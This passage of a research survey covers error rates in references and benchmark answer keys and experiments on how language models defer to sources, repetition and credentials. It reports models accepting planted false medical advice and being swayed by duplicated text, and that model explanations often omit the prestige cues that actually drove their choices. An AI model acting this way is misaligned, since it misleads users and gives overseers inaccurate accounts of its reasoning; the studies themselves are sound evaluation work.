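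The checker can also suggest corrections. It proposed fixes for 207 of 240 confirmed mistakes, and 157 of those fixes were right. That is 75.8% of the proposed fixes, which is the paper's headline figure, and 65% of all the confirmed mistakes.

The number of errors per paper is also a poor guide to how far to trust a particular sentence. If a paper makes 300 checkable statements and six are wrong, its error rate is 2%, close to the Wikipedia figure, even though nearly every paper contains a mistake.

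### Citations that do not support the claim

Few readers look up the sources that a text cites. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies that together checked 32,074 citations in the medical literature against their sources. The paper calls a mismatch between a claim and its cited source a quotation error, even if the writer paraphrased the source.

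An estimated 16.9% of citations are wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%), and 8.0% have a major error, which usually means that the source doesn't support the claim at all. One early study found confident statements about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, a brain disorder, that cited sources with no mention of the condition. The same study gave an example of a minor error, in which a writer cited a report on "42 patients" that had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A claim with a bad citation may still be true, but an assistant that assumes a cited source supports the claim would be wrong about one time in twelve, counting only the major errors.

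These rates depend heavily on the denominator. The earlier review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total at 25.4%. Many studies had divided errors by the number of references, although writers often cite the same reference more than once. When Jergas and Baethge estimated the missing citation counts and recalculated, the rate for the same 28 studies was 17.0%. *Accuracy of cited "facts" in medical research articles* also recalculated the rate and found errors in 14.5% of citations in original research articles, compared with 24.1 errors per hundred references. The fall from 25.4% to 16.9% is therefore not evidence that writers have become more careful. Baethge and Jergas found no trend in the error rate for citations published from 1984 to 2022.

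The review also compared journals' error rates with their impact factors, a common measure of reputation based on how often other researchers cite a journal's recent articles. Journals with higher impact factors had fewer quotation errors, but the rank correlation was only −0.25, where −1 would mean that a higher impact factor always came with a lower error rate. Results varied widely between studies, and the review's prediction interval suggests that a new study could find a total error rate anywhere from 5% to 46%.

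### Wrong answers in answer keys

Developers test language models on benchmarks, which are sets of tasks with an answer key. Experts write or vet many of the keys, and people who use the keys generally assume they are right.

SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks in which a model must fix a problem in real software. A fix is marked correct only if it passes all the hidden tests, which serve as the answer key. According to *SWE-bench Verified*, a page by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, 93 software developers vetted the tasks, with three reviewing each one. Epoch AI had earlier put the remaining error rate at 5–10%.

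OpenAI, which created this vetted version, later found many more errors in it. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in 59.4% of the tasks. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests rejected working solutions because they required details of one particular solution. One test required a function named `get_annotation`, which the task description never mentioned. In another 18.8% of the tasks, the tests checked for features that the description had left out.

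OpenAI chose tasks that its model often failed, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. But it means about 82 tasks are flawed, which is at least 16% of the 500 and well above Epoch AI's estimate.

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later withdrew the advice. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of that benchmark's tasks were broken too. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken, while human engineers put the number at 249. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes a task whose instructions specified one space while the hidden test required two. Other tests accepted incomplete fixes, so faulty tests can raise a model's score as well as lower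 it.

Mathematical answer keys have also contained errors. FrontierMath is a benchmark of research-level and other very hard problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* cites an estimate from the benchmark's initial release that 7% of its problems contained errors. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. The revised version came out in June, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12.

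The estimated error rate of *Humanity's Last Exam*, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions in many subjects, depends heavily on what counts as an error. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Not all of the 73% that were revised or left uncertain had wrong answers, because many needed changes for other reasons, such as ambiguous wording, and some of the uncertain ones may be fine. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) used a narrower definition on 99 of the physics questions and found 16 whose reference answer was incorrect or physically impossible. When Zhai and colleagues tested eight models on the items with a faulty question or answer, correcting the items raised the average score by 30 to 40 percentage points.

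Some answer keys contain errors that a model introduced. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (2025) examined a benchmark of medical calculations whose developers used GPT-4 to extract figures from patients' notes. In one case GPT-4 seems to have confused haemoglobin with albumin, a different blood protein, and extracted a value that no living patient could have. Another answer was wrong because the program that added up a coma score counted one component twice.

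### How a copied error gains authority

An error can become more credible each time someone copies it. As the 2035 glacier date passed from magazines to the IPCC, it gained a far more reputable source but no new evidence. Using a copy to confirm the original is circular, as it would be to cite the IPCC in support of the magazines' date.

The same thing can happen between an encyclopedia and an answer key, as a mistake about a French title shows. François de Bourbon-Montpensier received the duchy-peerage of Châtellerault in 1515. Semnani and colleagues found that Wikipedia's table of the dukes dated the title's creation 23 years too early. That gives 1492, the year he was born, so an editor may have entered his birth year by mistake.

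Semnani and colleagues use the case to show a problem with FEVEROUS, a benchmark for fact-checking programs that uses Wikipedia as evidence. Its labeling method relies on Wikipedia being consistent, so anyone checking a claim can stop at the first passage that supports it. If that passage is the faulty table, the benchmark counts the wrong date as correct. The team estimated that 7.3% of the claims FEVEROUS labels as supported contradict something elsewhere in Wikipedia. They put the share at 4.0% for AmbigQA, a set of questions that are each supposed to have a unique answer in Wikipedia.

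Suppose a developer then tests a model that learned the wrong date from the same table. The model's answer matches the key, but the match isn't independent confirmation because both got the date from one editor. In Goldman's example, followers who merely repeat what a guru says likewise add no evidence for it. A model that worked out the right date from the duke's biography would lose a mark.

Correcting an error in a reference doesn't correct copies of it elsewhere. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) describes how developers build new benchmarks from older ones and carry over wrong labels, which people rarely recheck after release. An editor could fix the Châtellerault table in a minute, but a label based on it would stay wrong until someone audited the benchmark. In medicine, about 5.3% of citations are secondary, pointing to a work that only cites the original finding.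 A reader tracing such a claim to its source has to follow at least one more link.

### What the rates imply about a single claim

A source's reputation is good evidence about a claim picked at random. Someone who accepts an arbitrary fact from Wikipedia will only occasionally accept one that another article contradicts. But a claim is no longer a random pick once a reader has noticed something odd about it. The table compares the two situations for references where surveys measured both or set a lower limit.

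| Reference and type of fault | Share in the reference as a whole | Share among suspicious items |
|---|---:|---:|
| English Wikipedia: contradicted facts | at least 3.3% | 52% of 44 facts that CLAIRE flagged |
| SWE-bench Verified: flawed tasks | at least 16% | 59% of 138 tasks that o3 often failed |
| SWE-Bench Pro: broken tasks, by the engineers' count | at least 34% | 87% of 286 tasks that a filter flagged |
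| HH-RLHF: wrong preference labels | about 18% | 32% of labels that an audit flagged |

The last row comes from *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), which audited a dataset where people had chosen the better of two chatbot replies. AI models decided which labels were wrong. Three models from different companies gave the same verdict on only 48% of the pairs, so the comparison between flagged and random labels is more informative than the percentage for either group.

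Suspicion of a reference can also be mistaken. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examined cybersecurity questions on which at least half of the models tested gave the same answer and the answer key gave a different one. A model checked these questions against official security databases and similar sources and found only 23.8% of them mislabelled. Language models learn from much the same text, so several of them can easily make the same mistake.

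Once a check flags a claim, how much the source's reputation should still count depends on how often the check flags correct claims. Suppose a check catches every error and wrongly flags 3% of correct claims, which is roughly CLAIRE's rate. By the formula in the last section, a flagged claim is wrong with probability 0.25 if its source errs 1% of the time, and 0.64 if its source errs 5% of the time. The better source still deserves more trust, but the chance that its claim is wrong has risen from 1% to 25%. If the check wrongly flags only one correct claim in a thousand, the probabilities are 0.91 and 0.98, and a reader should reject the claim whichever source it came from.

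## Experiments in which an authority backs a false answer

Researchers can measure how much a language model relies on a source's name by keeping a claim fixed, changing who backs it, and counting how many answers change. In the glacier example, an experimenter could attribute the average of 135.2 metres a year to the IPCC in one prompt and to an anonymous blogger in another. If the assistant accepts the figure only from the IPCC, the name must have made the difference, because nothing else changed.

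Authority bias means giving a source more weight than its reliability warrants. A changed answer shows that the source influenced the model, but not that the model gave it too much weight. Most of these experiments can't establish whether it did, because their sources have no track record. The experiments also differ in whether the model was able to check the claim and whether the setup let it do so.

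### Early models judged pages by relevance

In the first experiments of this kind, signs of credibility had little effect on models' answers. For *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) had GPT-4 write contentious yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer, and used Google to collect web pages on both sides. They gave a model one paragraph arguing for each answer and told it to use only those two paragraphs. They paired each paragraph with at least five opposing ones and tested every pair in both orders, because the order can affect a model's answer. A paragraph's win rate was the share of its tests in which the model gave the answer the paragraph supported.

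The researchers had another model edit the paragraphs to see what made one win. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone, which earlier studies had found to impress human readers, made no difference or lowered the win rate. Adding an opening sentence that identified the question the paragraph addressed raised the win rate substantially, although that sentence contained no evidence.

The five models, which included GPT-4 and Llama 2, are now old. The experiment also tested only signs of credibility within the text. Wan and colleagues left out web addresses, publication dates and page headings, so their results don't show how a model responds to a source's name. They also found that when models rated single paragraphs for convincingness from 1 to 5, the ratings had little to do with which paragraphs swayed their answers, so asking a model what convinces it is a poor substitute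 for observing its behavior.

### A ranking of invented sources

Schuster, Gautam and Markert added the missing source names in *Whose Facts Win?*. They tested 13 openly available models from four families, with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They described 373 fictional people, buildings, events and other entities in tables, then changed one detail at a time, such as a person's nationality, to make 7,440 pairs of contradictory tables. The models couldn't know the right answer from training, and the researchers chose details that made both versions equally plausible.

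They invented the sources too. These were newspapers and government agencies in fictional places, private individuals with common American names, and social media users with random usernames such as @GrantedMortal7505. The model saw both tables and had to choose answer A or answer B. The researchers recorded the probability it gave to each, first without sources and then with them. They defined source preference as the difference:

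SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

Suppose a model gives A a probability of 0.50 when neither table has a source, and 0.60 when A comes from a government agency and B from a newspaper. Its preference for the agency is then 10 percentage points. Subtracting the 0.50 removes any preference the model had for answer A itself. The researchers also presented every pair in both orders and averaged the results over all pairs.

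Every model preferred a table with any source to one marked "No source available". 11 of the 13 models preferred both kinds of institution to both kinds of individual. Overall, the models ranked government first, then newspapers, with private individuals and social media users at the bottom. Each model's preferences were also consistent, so one that preferred government to newspapers and newspapers to individuals also preferred government to individuals.

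All the models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and social media users with more followers. An academic title, a person's age or gender, and whether a newspaper was local had only weak effects. When the researchers asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible, the models usually chose the source they had favoured in practice, but showed a stronger preference for it. But in 38 of 195 comparisons, a model named one source as more credible and favoured the other when resolving conflicts.

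None of this is evidence of authority bias, because the tables contained nothing the models could check, and a civil registry is probably a better guide to someone's nationality than a random social media account. The preferences resemble the starting level of trust in the probability model.

### Repetition outweighs the ranking

The models made mistakes when the researchers showed them the same table twice. The researchers paired conflicting answers from a government agency and social media, the highest- and lowest-ranked sources, then added support for the social media answer in three ways. The table below shows how far each addition moved the average preference across models.

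| Support for the social media answer | Shift in preference (percentage points) |
|---|---:|
| Two users, each with an identical copy of the table | 33.9 |
| Two users, both named above a single table | 6.2 |
| One user, whose table appears twice | 30.0 |

With two copies of the table, all the models switched from the government's answer to the social media answer, even when both copies came from the same user. When two users shared one table, the models kept the government's answer. They responded mainly to how often the text appeared and hardly at all to how many people vouched for it. This is close to the reverse of how corroboration should work, since a second user might add evidence that a second copy can't.

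Retrieval systems can easily create this situation, since several websites may carry the same press release. Someone who wants a model to believe a false claim may only need to publish it more than once. Telling the models to assess the sources and ignore simple repetition weakened the effect, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

Schuster and colleagues then trained a small model, Gemma 3 4B, to resist repetition. They kept a frozen copy of the original as a teacher and adjusted a second copy, the student, to reduce this quantity:

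Loss = 0.2 × D(teacher without repetition, student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher without repetition, student with repetition)

*D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The first term penalises the student for departing from the teacher's ordinary preferences. The second, which has four times the weight, penalises it for changing its answer when one table appears twice. The researchers trained the student only on examples with newspapers and private individuals as sources, and tested it on government agencies and social media users.

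The trained model also received an instruction to consider credibility. Repeating a table shifted its preference between government and social media by 33.2 points before training and 7.2 points afterwards, a fall of 78%. Its preference for government rose from 3.4 to 9.1 points, so repetition no longer reversed the ranking, though the margin was narrow. When the model chose between government and an unnamed source, the effect of repetition fell by 79%, and the model kept 72.5% of its original preference for government.

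This method makes a model's preferences more stable without making them more accurate. If the teacher trusts the wrong source, the student learns to keep trusting that source. Schuster and colleagues also point out that deleting duplicates would have solved the problem in their experiment. In a real collection of documents, duplicates are harder to find, and deleting them without regard to source could remove genuine agreement between sources.

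### Experts who endorse wrong exam answers

With exam questions, unlike invented tables, a model may know the answer or be able to work it out. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) tested 11 models with up to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions in algebra, law and medicine. After each question they added one line stating, without reasons, that a person of a certain rank thought the answer was, say, B. Each subject had four ranks, and a person of each rank endorsed the right answer in one version of the question and a wrong answer in another.

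The table gives the results for a small version of DeepSeek-R1 on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions. Without an endorsement, the model answered 54.3% of them correctly.

| Who endorses an answer | Change in accuracy if the answer is right (points) | Change in accuracy if the answer is wrong (points) |
|---|---:|---:|
| First-year medical student | −12.7 | −1.9 |
| Third-year medical student | −4.9 | −3.3 |
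| Chief medical resident | +11.6 | −9.3 |
| Board-certified physician | +38.1 | −35.6 |

When a physician endorsed a wrong answer, the model's accuracy fell to 18.7%, and 61% of its answers differed from those it gave without an endorsement, compared with 20% when a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer. The model also became more certain of its answers when the physician was wrong. In most of the other tests, accuracy also fell most when the highest-ranked source endorsed the wrong answer, though the differences between the lower ranks were less regular.

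Whether the model trusts physicians too much depends on how often physicians are right, which the experiment doesn't measure. It presents right and wrong endorsements in equal numbers. If physicians were right 90% of the time and their mistakes fell evenly across the questions, the table implies this model would answer 85% of the questions correctly, far better than on its own. It would do as well as on its own if physicians were right only 48% of the time. The first-year student's endorsement lowered accuracy even when it was correct, so the model would do worse with the student's help however good the student was. In this case, the model seems to trust the source too little.

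Mammen and colleagues conclude that models built for reasoning are about as susceptible as others. But they read each model's probabilities for the answer letters straight after the question, without letting it reason first, and some reasoning models then did little better than chance. Qwen3-4B-Thinking scored 25.7% on MedQA without an endorsement, about what guessing among four options would give. Its score rose to 47.7% when a first-year student endorsed a *wrong* answer. Ruling out the student's choice and guessing among the other three would have raised it only to about 33%, so the endorsement must have changed something besides the model's trust. A low score of this kind is weak evidence of what the model would do if it could work through the problem first.

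The researchers also tried to reduce the effect by changing the models' internal activity. They measured how this activity differed between expert-sounding and novice-sounding answers, then subtracted the difference while the model answered. This brought accuracy back towards normal when a physician endorsed a wrong answer. Their comparison didn't include physicians who were right, so the correction may also make models disregard good advice.

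### When the user supplies the false passage

In a retrieval system, the model may have to choose between a passage from the database and one the user pasted in. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Trust Humans More, That's a Problem!*, took passages from a reading-comprehension dataset built on Wikipedia and made a false version of each by replacing the answer with a wrong one. They had a language model reword one passage in each pair so that the two weren't nearly identical. Either the database supplied the true passage and the user the false one, or the reverse.

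All six models, which included ChatGPT-3.5 and Llama 2, made more mistakes when the false passage came from the user, with up to a threefold difference. The user's passage also had more influence when it was correct. Errors were most common when the false answer was a number, because the surrounding text gives few clues to whether a number fits. It is much easier to notice that New York has replaced Egypt in a passage about deserts and pyramids.

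A further test suggests that the models relied on who supplied the passage because they couldn't tell which passage was false. When Li and colleagues asked five of the models which of two passages was more credible, with the sources labelled, the models picked the true one only 49% to 59% of the time, close to chance. They could read the passages, since they answered the question correctly 88% to 94% of the time when given only the true one.

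The researchers therefore added an external content check, which finds sentences that contradict each other, breaks them into single facts, looks these up with a web search, and passes the resulting credibility scores to the model. This reduced the preference for the user's passage more than extra training or asking the model to judge credibility first, but it takes more computation.

Li and colleagues call this preference authority bias. They distinguish it from sycophancy because the user expresses no opinion and only wants a correct answer. It is still closer to sycophancy than to deference towards a third party, because the false passage's only advantage is that the user supplied it. The model may also be obeying the user, who asks it in the prompt to read the user's own paragraphs before answering but makes no such request about the passage from the database. With a stronger label, a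 third party can influence models more than the user does. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) found that a note crediting a wrong answer to a verified source misled models more often than a user who claimed expertise did.

### Confidence can rise without accuracy

A source might also affect how sure a model is without changing its answer. In *From Evidence to Belief*, Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025) tested whether models' confidence follows the rules of Bayesian epistemology, which treats belief as a probability that evidence should raise or lower. One rule is that stronger evidence for a claim should raise its probability more than weaker evidence. Another, calibration, is that confidence should match accuracy, so that a model is right about 80% of the time when it is 80% sure.

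The researchers gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o science questions with evidence that always contained the correct answer. One comparison varied whether the evidence came from a highly reputable source or from an anonymous post or individual. Others varied how detailed or recent the evidence was, and whether it came from a controlled experiment.

Taken together, the stronger versions made the models more confident. The increase was statistically significant when the models stated their confidence as a number (p = 0.015) and when the researchers measured it by sampling several answers (p = 0.038). The probabilities the models gave to the words of their answers showed no such increase. In the tests with stated confidence, both models were less accurate with the reputable source than with the anonymous one, although they could read the right answer in both cases. With repeated sampling, the reputable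 source improved accuracy.

The probability model recommends raising confidence when a source is more credible, so that part of the behaviour is reasonable. But stated confidence rose without a matching gain in accuracy. Stated confidence also failed to track accuracy when the evidence was false. On one set of science questions, false evidence cut GPT-3.5's accuracy from 67% to 57%, but its average stated confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.83, so a user relying on that confidence would have had almost no warning. Both models date from 2024 or earlier, and the researchers tested GPT-4o on only 200 questions per dataset.

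### False advice in hospital notes

The largest of these experiments comes from medicine. Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested 20 models in more than 3.4 million runs and published the results in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2026. According to HealthManagement.org's *Accessing LLM Vulnerability to Medical Misinformation*, they used real hospital discharge notes in which physicians had inserted one fabricated recommendation, 140 examples of health misinformation from public forums, and simulated cases that physicians had written and checked. The basic prompt explicitly asked the model to identify incorrect or fabricated medical information.

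The models accepted the false claim in nearly a third of the basic prompts. The share was close to half for discharge notes and much lower for social media posts. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?*, a press release from the medical school that led the work, gives the example of a note telling patients with bleeding from an inflamed oesophagus to drink cold milk. Several models treated this as ordinary advice. Larger models generally did better. Models with fewer than 10 billion parameters accepted more than 45% of false claims on average, while those with more than 30 billion usually accepted less than 25%.

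Reuters' *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate* (2026) attributes the gap between hospital notes and social media to the authority of the source. That is one possible explanation, but the false claims also differed. The forum posts contained common health rumours, which people may have debunked many times in the models' training data. The physicians' fabrications were new, and each appeared in an otherwise genuine document. To isolate the effect of the source, an experimenter would have to put the same false sentence in both a discharge note and a forum post.

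Another part of the study did hold the claim fixed. The researchers presented each case again with prompts built around ten kinds of faulty argument. Most of these reduced acceptance of the false claim or made no significant difference. An appeal to popularity, the argument that something must be true because many people believe it, had the largest effect and cut acceptance from nearly a third to about an eighth. Only two kinds raised acceptance overall, the appeal to authority and the slippery slope, which warns that a small step will lead to disaster. The appeal to authority raised acceptance for discharge notes and simulated cases but made no real difference for social media posts.

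Models therefore seem to recognise "everyone believes it" as a bad argument, perhaps because it often accompanies misinformation online. They are less ready to treat "an expert says so" as a bad argument, and it is a better one, since experts are right more often than rumours are. The popularity result contrasts with the experiment on invented sources, where higher follower counts and repeated tables made a claim more persuasive. The two studies used different models and tasks, but a model may well resist popularity when it is offered as an argument and still respond to it as a feature of the input.

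### True claims with bad citations

The studies so far mostly tested whether authority makes a model accept something false. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, RN and Kumar, 2026) also tested what a citation does to a true claim. Its benchmark is called AuthorityBench but is unrelated to the one in Yao's *AuthorityBench* (2026), which found that filtering retrieved documents by authority improved a model's answers. Khurana and colleagues took 110,282 true and false claims in general knowledge, science, law and medicine, and attached a real or fabricated citation to each, giving four groups of roughly equal size. A second language model then judged whether each response from the tested models was a hallucination, meaning that it contained false content.

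Khurana and colleagues found that adding a citation of either kind raised the hallucination rate in all seven models they tested. The rate was highest for true claims with fabricated citations, where it was 3 to 22 percentage points higher than for true claims without a citation. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it rose from 32% to 47%. They describe this as a failure of reasoning under pressure from authority.

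Fabricated citations raised Llama 3.1 8B's error rate by 22 points on true claims and lowered it by 14 points on false ones. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 mini showed the same pattern. These models became more sceptical of any claim that carried a citation. If they had deferred to the citations, which supported the claims they accompanied, they would have made fewer errors on true claims and more on false ones. Two Gemma models and Phi-4 Mini made more errors on both kinds of claim, which neither deference nor scepticism explains. The citations may have distracted them.

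Some of that suspicion may have been reasonable. If a prompt supports a well-known fact with an article that doesn't exist, a careful assistant should say that the fact is right and the citation looks wrong. The judge could only mark a response as a hallucination or not, so it could easily have given the same label to a response that reasonably questioned the citation without clearly affirming the fact and to one that wrongly called the fact false. Two human annotators also labelled a sample of 1,500 responses and mostly agreed, but their agreement doesn't show that the errors were real if they had to choose between the same two labels.

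The "real" citations had a similar problem. For general knowledge, the researchers had no citations that belonged to the claims, so they borrowed authors, journals and years from the other three subjects. In medicine, they took the claims from an exam dataset and the citations from a separate collection of research papers. Those papers exist, but they may not support the claims. If a model can detect a mismatch, that is a reason for doubt even though the citation is real.

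The results by subject partly support this reading. With fabricated citations, the error rate on true general-knowledge claims was at least 77% in two models. The error rate usually changed least in law, where the real citations came from the same court documents as the claims. DeepSeek V3.2's error rate on legal claims was 7% with legal citations and 36% with citations from other fields. But Claude Haiku 4.5 responded the same way whether or not the citation came from the same field as the claim, so a mismatch between fields can't explain its errors.

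An earlier experiment also suggests that a suspicious endorsement can improve a model's judgement. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) had models judge which of several answers was best and added authoritative-sounding support to the wrong ones. Accuracy rose by 8% on one dataset of human preferences, perhaps because the claim of authority led the models to re-examine the answer. The models were more easily misled on factual questions. In one chemistry problem, DeepSeek-R1 reached the right judgement, then switched to the answer with a citation.

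Khurana and colleagues also varied the prestige of the publication venue across four levels and found that it made almost no difference. Error rates differed by at most 3.7 points between levels in any model and didn't rise or fall steadily with prestige. A fabricated article attributed to *Nature* had about the same effect as one attributed to an obscure journal. The wording around the citation mattered more. Citations that opened with "According to" and the source tended to produce the most errors, and those that gave only an author's name and a year usually produced the fewest.

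This null result is about error rates, not acceptance rates, so it could hide an effect of prestige. Suppose a prestigious journal makes a model 5 percentage points more likely to accept any claim. The model's error rate will then fall by 5 points on true claims and rise by 5 points on false ones. The benchmark has equal numbers of each, so if the comparison pools them, the effects cancel and prestige seems not to matter. The result also applies only to citations attached to a claim, and prestige does affect models in other tasks, such as choosing between papers.

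### What forced choices and invented sources leave open

When two equally plausible tables contradict each other, it is often sensible to answer that nobody can tell which is right. A forced choice rules this answer out and can make a slight leaning look like a belief. Schuster and colleagues repeated part of their experiment with "Can't be answered" as a third option. Most models still rarely chose it, but three gave it a probability above 40% when the tables had no sources. The ranking of sources stayed the same in 11 of the 13 models, so it wasn't merely a product of the forced choice. The experiment doesn't show how often this ranking would decide a real answer, because an assistant writing freely could report both versions, name their sources or search for a third.

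Forced choices also leave little room for content checking. A model could calculate the answers to the algebra questions in the study by Mammen and colleagues, but it has no space to do so when it must name a letter immediately. The results show how much an expert's opinion affects a model's first guess, but not whether a model that had solved the problem would abandon its solution because a professor disagreed. Abandoning a worked solution would be much stronger evidence of authority bias.

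Invented facts and sources prevent a model from relying on what it learned about a real newspaper or person, so the experimenter can be sure that the type of source caused the change. But an invented newspaper has no error rate, so nobody can say whether a 10-point preference for it is too large, too small or about right. And since the conflicting facts are equally plausible by design, the experiments can't show how strong a source has to be before a model will accept something implausible from it, the case that troubled Hume.

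A ranking of source types may also fail for particular sources and topics. Schuster and colleagues cite a 1951 study in which American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*, although the models' ranking places newspapers above individuals. A model that applied the ranking without considering who knew about the subject would have chosen *Pravda*.

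## Experiments in which the same text carries different names

An assistant often has to choose between sources when no choice is simply right or wrong, such as when a user asks for a news story to read or a paper to start with. Researchers can't count mistakes in these tasks, but they can give a model the same text under different names and see whether its choice changes. Most of these experiments use real names, such as *The New York Times* or Stanford, so the models can draw on what they learned about each source in training.

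### The same story from different outlets

Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, tested 12 models from six providers. They had ChatGPT write two versions of a news story, or reword the title and abstract of a real paper in two ways, and labelled each version with a different source. The model then chose the article that met higher journalistic standards, or the paper that better suited a university seminar. For each source, the researchers calculated a preference percentage:

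Preference percentage = 100 × comparisons the source won / comparisons it took part in

If only the text mattered, every source would score about 50%. The larger models deviated most from 50%, and models with strong preferences mostly agreed on how to rank the sources.

The ranking changed with the subject. *The New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. In a similar test with online shops, Best Buy won 97% of the time for electronics and 51% for groceries. Unlike a fixed ranking of newspapers above individuals, the models' rankings reflected each source's likely expertise, though imperfectly. For papers on computational linguistics, the physics and mathematics journal *Symmetry* ranked above a specialist conference on machine translation.

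The models were worse at recognising one source under several names. GPT-4.1 Nano preferred Associated Press Fact Check 80% of the time when the label gave its name, but had almost no preference for it when the label was its handle on X, @apfactcheck (53%), or the address of its X page (51%). Khan and colleagues warn that an impostor could exploit this weakness by inventing a handle that resembles a trusted name.

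Models also treated equivalent credentials differently. Some favoured an outlet more or less depending on whether its label gave its age or its founding year. But the models uniformly favoured higher values of the h5-index, a citation measure for journals and conferences.

A preference of 96% is very consistent, but it may not be strong. Khan and colleagues turned off the random variation in the models' answers, so even a slight leaning towards one journal could decide every comparison between equally good texts. A low score can also mislead. Two of the smallest models gave every online shop exactly the same score, which would happen if they always picked the first product, or always picked the second, regardless of its label.

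The researchers got better evidence of how strongly names affect a model's choices from articles that really differed. They collected coverage of 3,855 events from AllSides, a website that presents articles from left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning outlets side by side. A model saw all three articles on an event and chose one to publish. In some runs the researchers hid the outlets' names, and in others they swapped them, so that a right-leaning article might appear under a left-leaning outlet's name.

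Most of the larger models favoured left-leaning and centrist outlets, and swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles they chose. Right-leaning articles did better under the names of left-leaning or centrist outlets. A researcher who looked only at the original choices could therefore think the models preferred those outlets' political views when they preferred the outlets themselves. *Media Source Matters More Than Content* (Dai, Cao and colleagues, 2025) likewise attributes political bias in the sources that models cite more to the outlets than to their content.

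### Recommending papers with exchanged credentials

In *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation*, Jinadu, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They wrote 250 questions about computer science, and for each one the model had to recommend one of ten real papers. It saw every paper's title, abstract, venue and citation count, and its authors' affiliations and h-indices. (A researcher with an h-index of 20 has 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.)

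In a second condition, the researchers swapped the credentials of high- and low-ranking papers but kept the titles and abstracts unchanged. In a third, they gave middle-ranking papers inflated credentials. Across all conditions and three versions of the instructions, they collected 17,898 usable recommendations.

When the researchers exchanged credentials, 39.2% of recommendations differed from the ones the models made with the original credentials. This flip rate was 21.7% when the researchers inflated the credentials. For exchanged credentials, it ranged from 22.4% for GPT-5.4 to 63.2% for a small Llama model.

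Some of these changes are probably due to chance. The models ran on their default settings, which usually allow different answers to the same prompt, and the paper doesn't give a flip rate for repeated runs of identical prompts. Each group of papers' share of the recommendations is more informative, because chance variation should leave it about the same.

| Papers' original rank | Original credentials | Exchanged credentials | Inflated credentials | Share of candidates |
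|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Top | 52.1% | 32.5% | 49.1% | 30% |
| Middle | 20.8% | 29.0% | 22.8% | 30% |
| Low | 11.8% | 20.2% | 12.0% | 20% |
| Recent papers | 15.3% | 18.3% | 16.1% | 20% |

Exchanging credentials lowered the top papers' share by 19.6 percentage points, so the credentials must have decided at least about a fifth of the recommendations. The evidence for an effect of inflated credentials is much weaker, because they raised the middle group's share by only two percentage points, although more than a fifth of recommendations changed.

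The abstracts also seem to have influenced the models' recommendations. After the exchange, low-ranking papers received 20.2% of recommendations, which only matches their share of the candidates. If credentials alone had mattered, those papers should have received a larger share.

To find out which credentials mattered most, Jinadu and colleagues ran a pilot with three small models. Each model chose among ten entries that had the same title and abstract but different credentials. A regression then estimated how well each credential predicted the choice, and the researchers combined the results into an authority score:

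Authority = 0.353 × venue + 0.292 × median h-index + 0.187 × highest h-index + 0.137 × citations + 0.031 × affiliation

Each credential is scored from 0 to 1 relative to other papers on the topic. Venue has the largest weight and affiliation almost none. But these weights are only shares of the credentials' total influence, which was small in the pilot. The regression had a McFadden R² of 0.033, where 1 would mean perfect prediction. The entries differed only in credentials and position, so most of the models' choices must have depended on position or chance.

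### Telling a model to ignore prestige

Jinadu and colleagues tried two instructions meant to reduce the effect. The mild one told the model not to consider author fame, institution, h-index or citation counts. The strong one told it to ignore all signs of prestige, including venue, and judge only by the abstract.

| Instruction | Explanations that mention authority | Flip rate with exchanged credentials |
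|---|---:|---:|
| Neutral | 31.6% | 44.2% |
| Mild | 13.4% | 41.9% |
| Strong | 7.6% | 31.4% |

The strong instruction cut mentions of authority by about three-quarters but the flip rate by less than a third. The true gap between these reductions may be narrower, since an instruction to ignore prestige wouldn't remove flips due to chance. If chance accounted for 15 points of the flip rate in each row, the strong instruction would have reduced the remaining flip rate from about 29 points to 16, or by 44%.

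Mentions also fell partly because both instructions required the model to explain its choice only in terms of technical merit or research content. Someone who checked for bias by reading the explanations would miss much of it. Only 8.3% of GPT-5.4's explanations mentioned authority.

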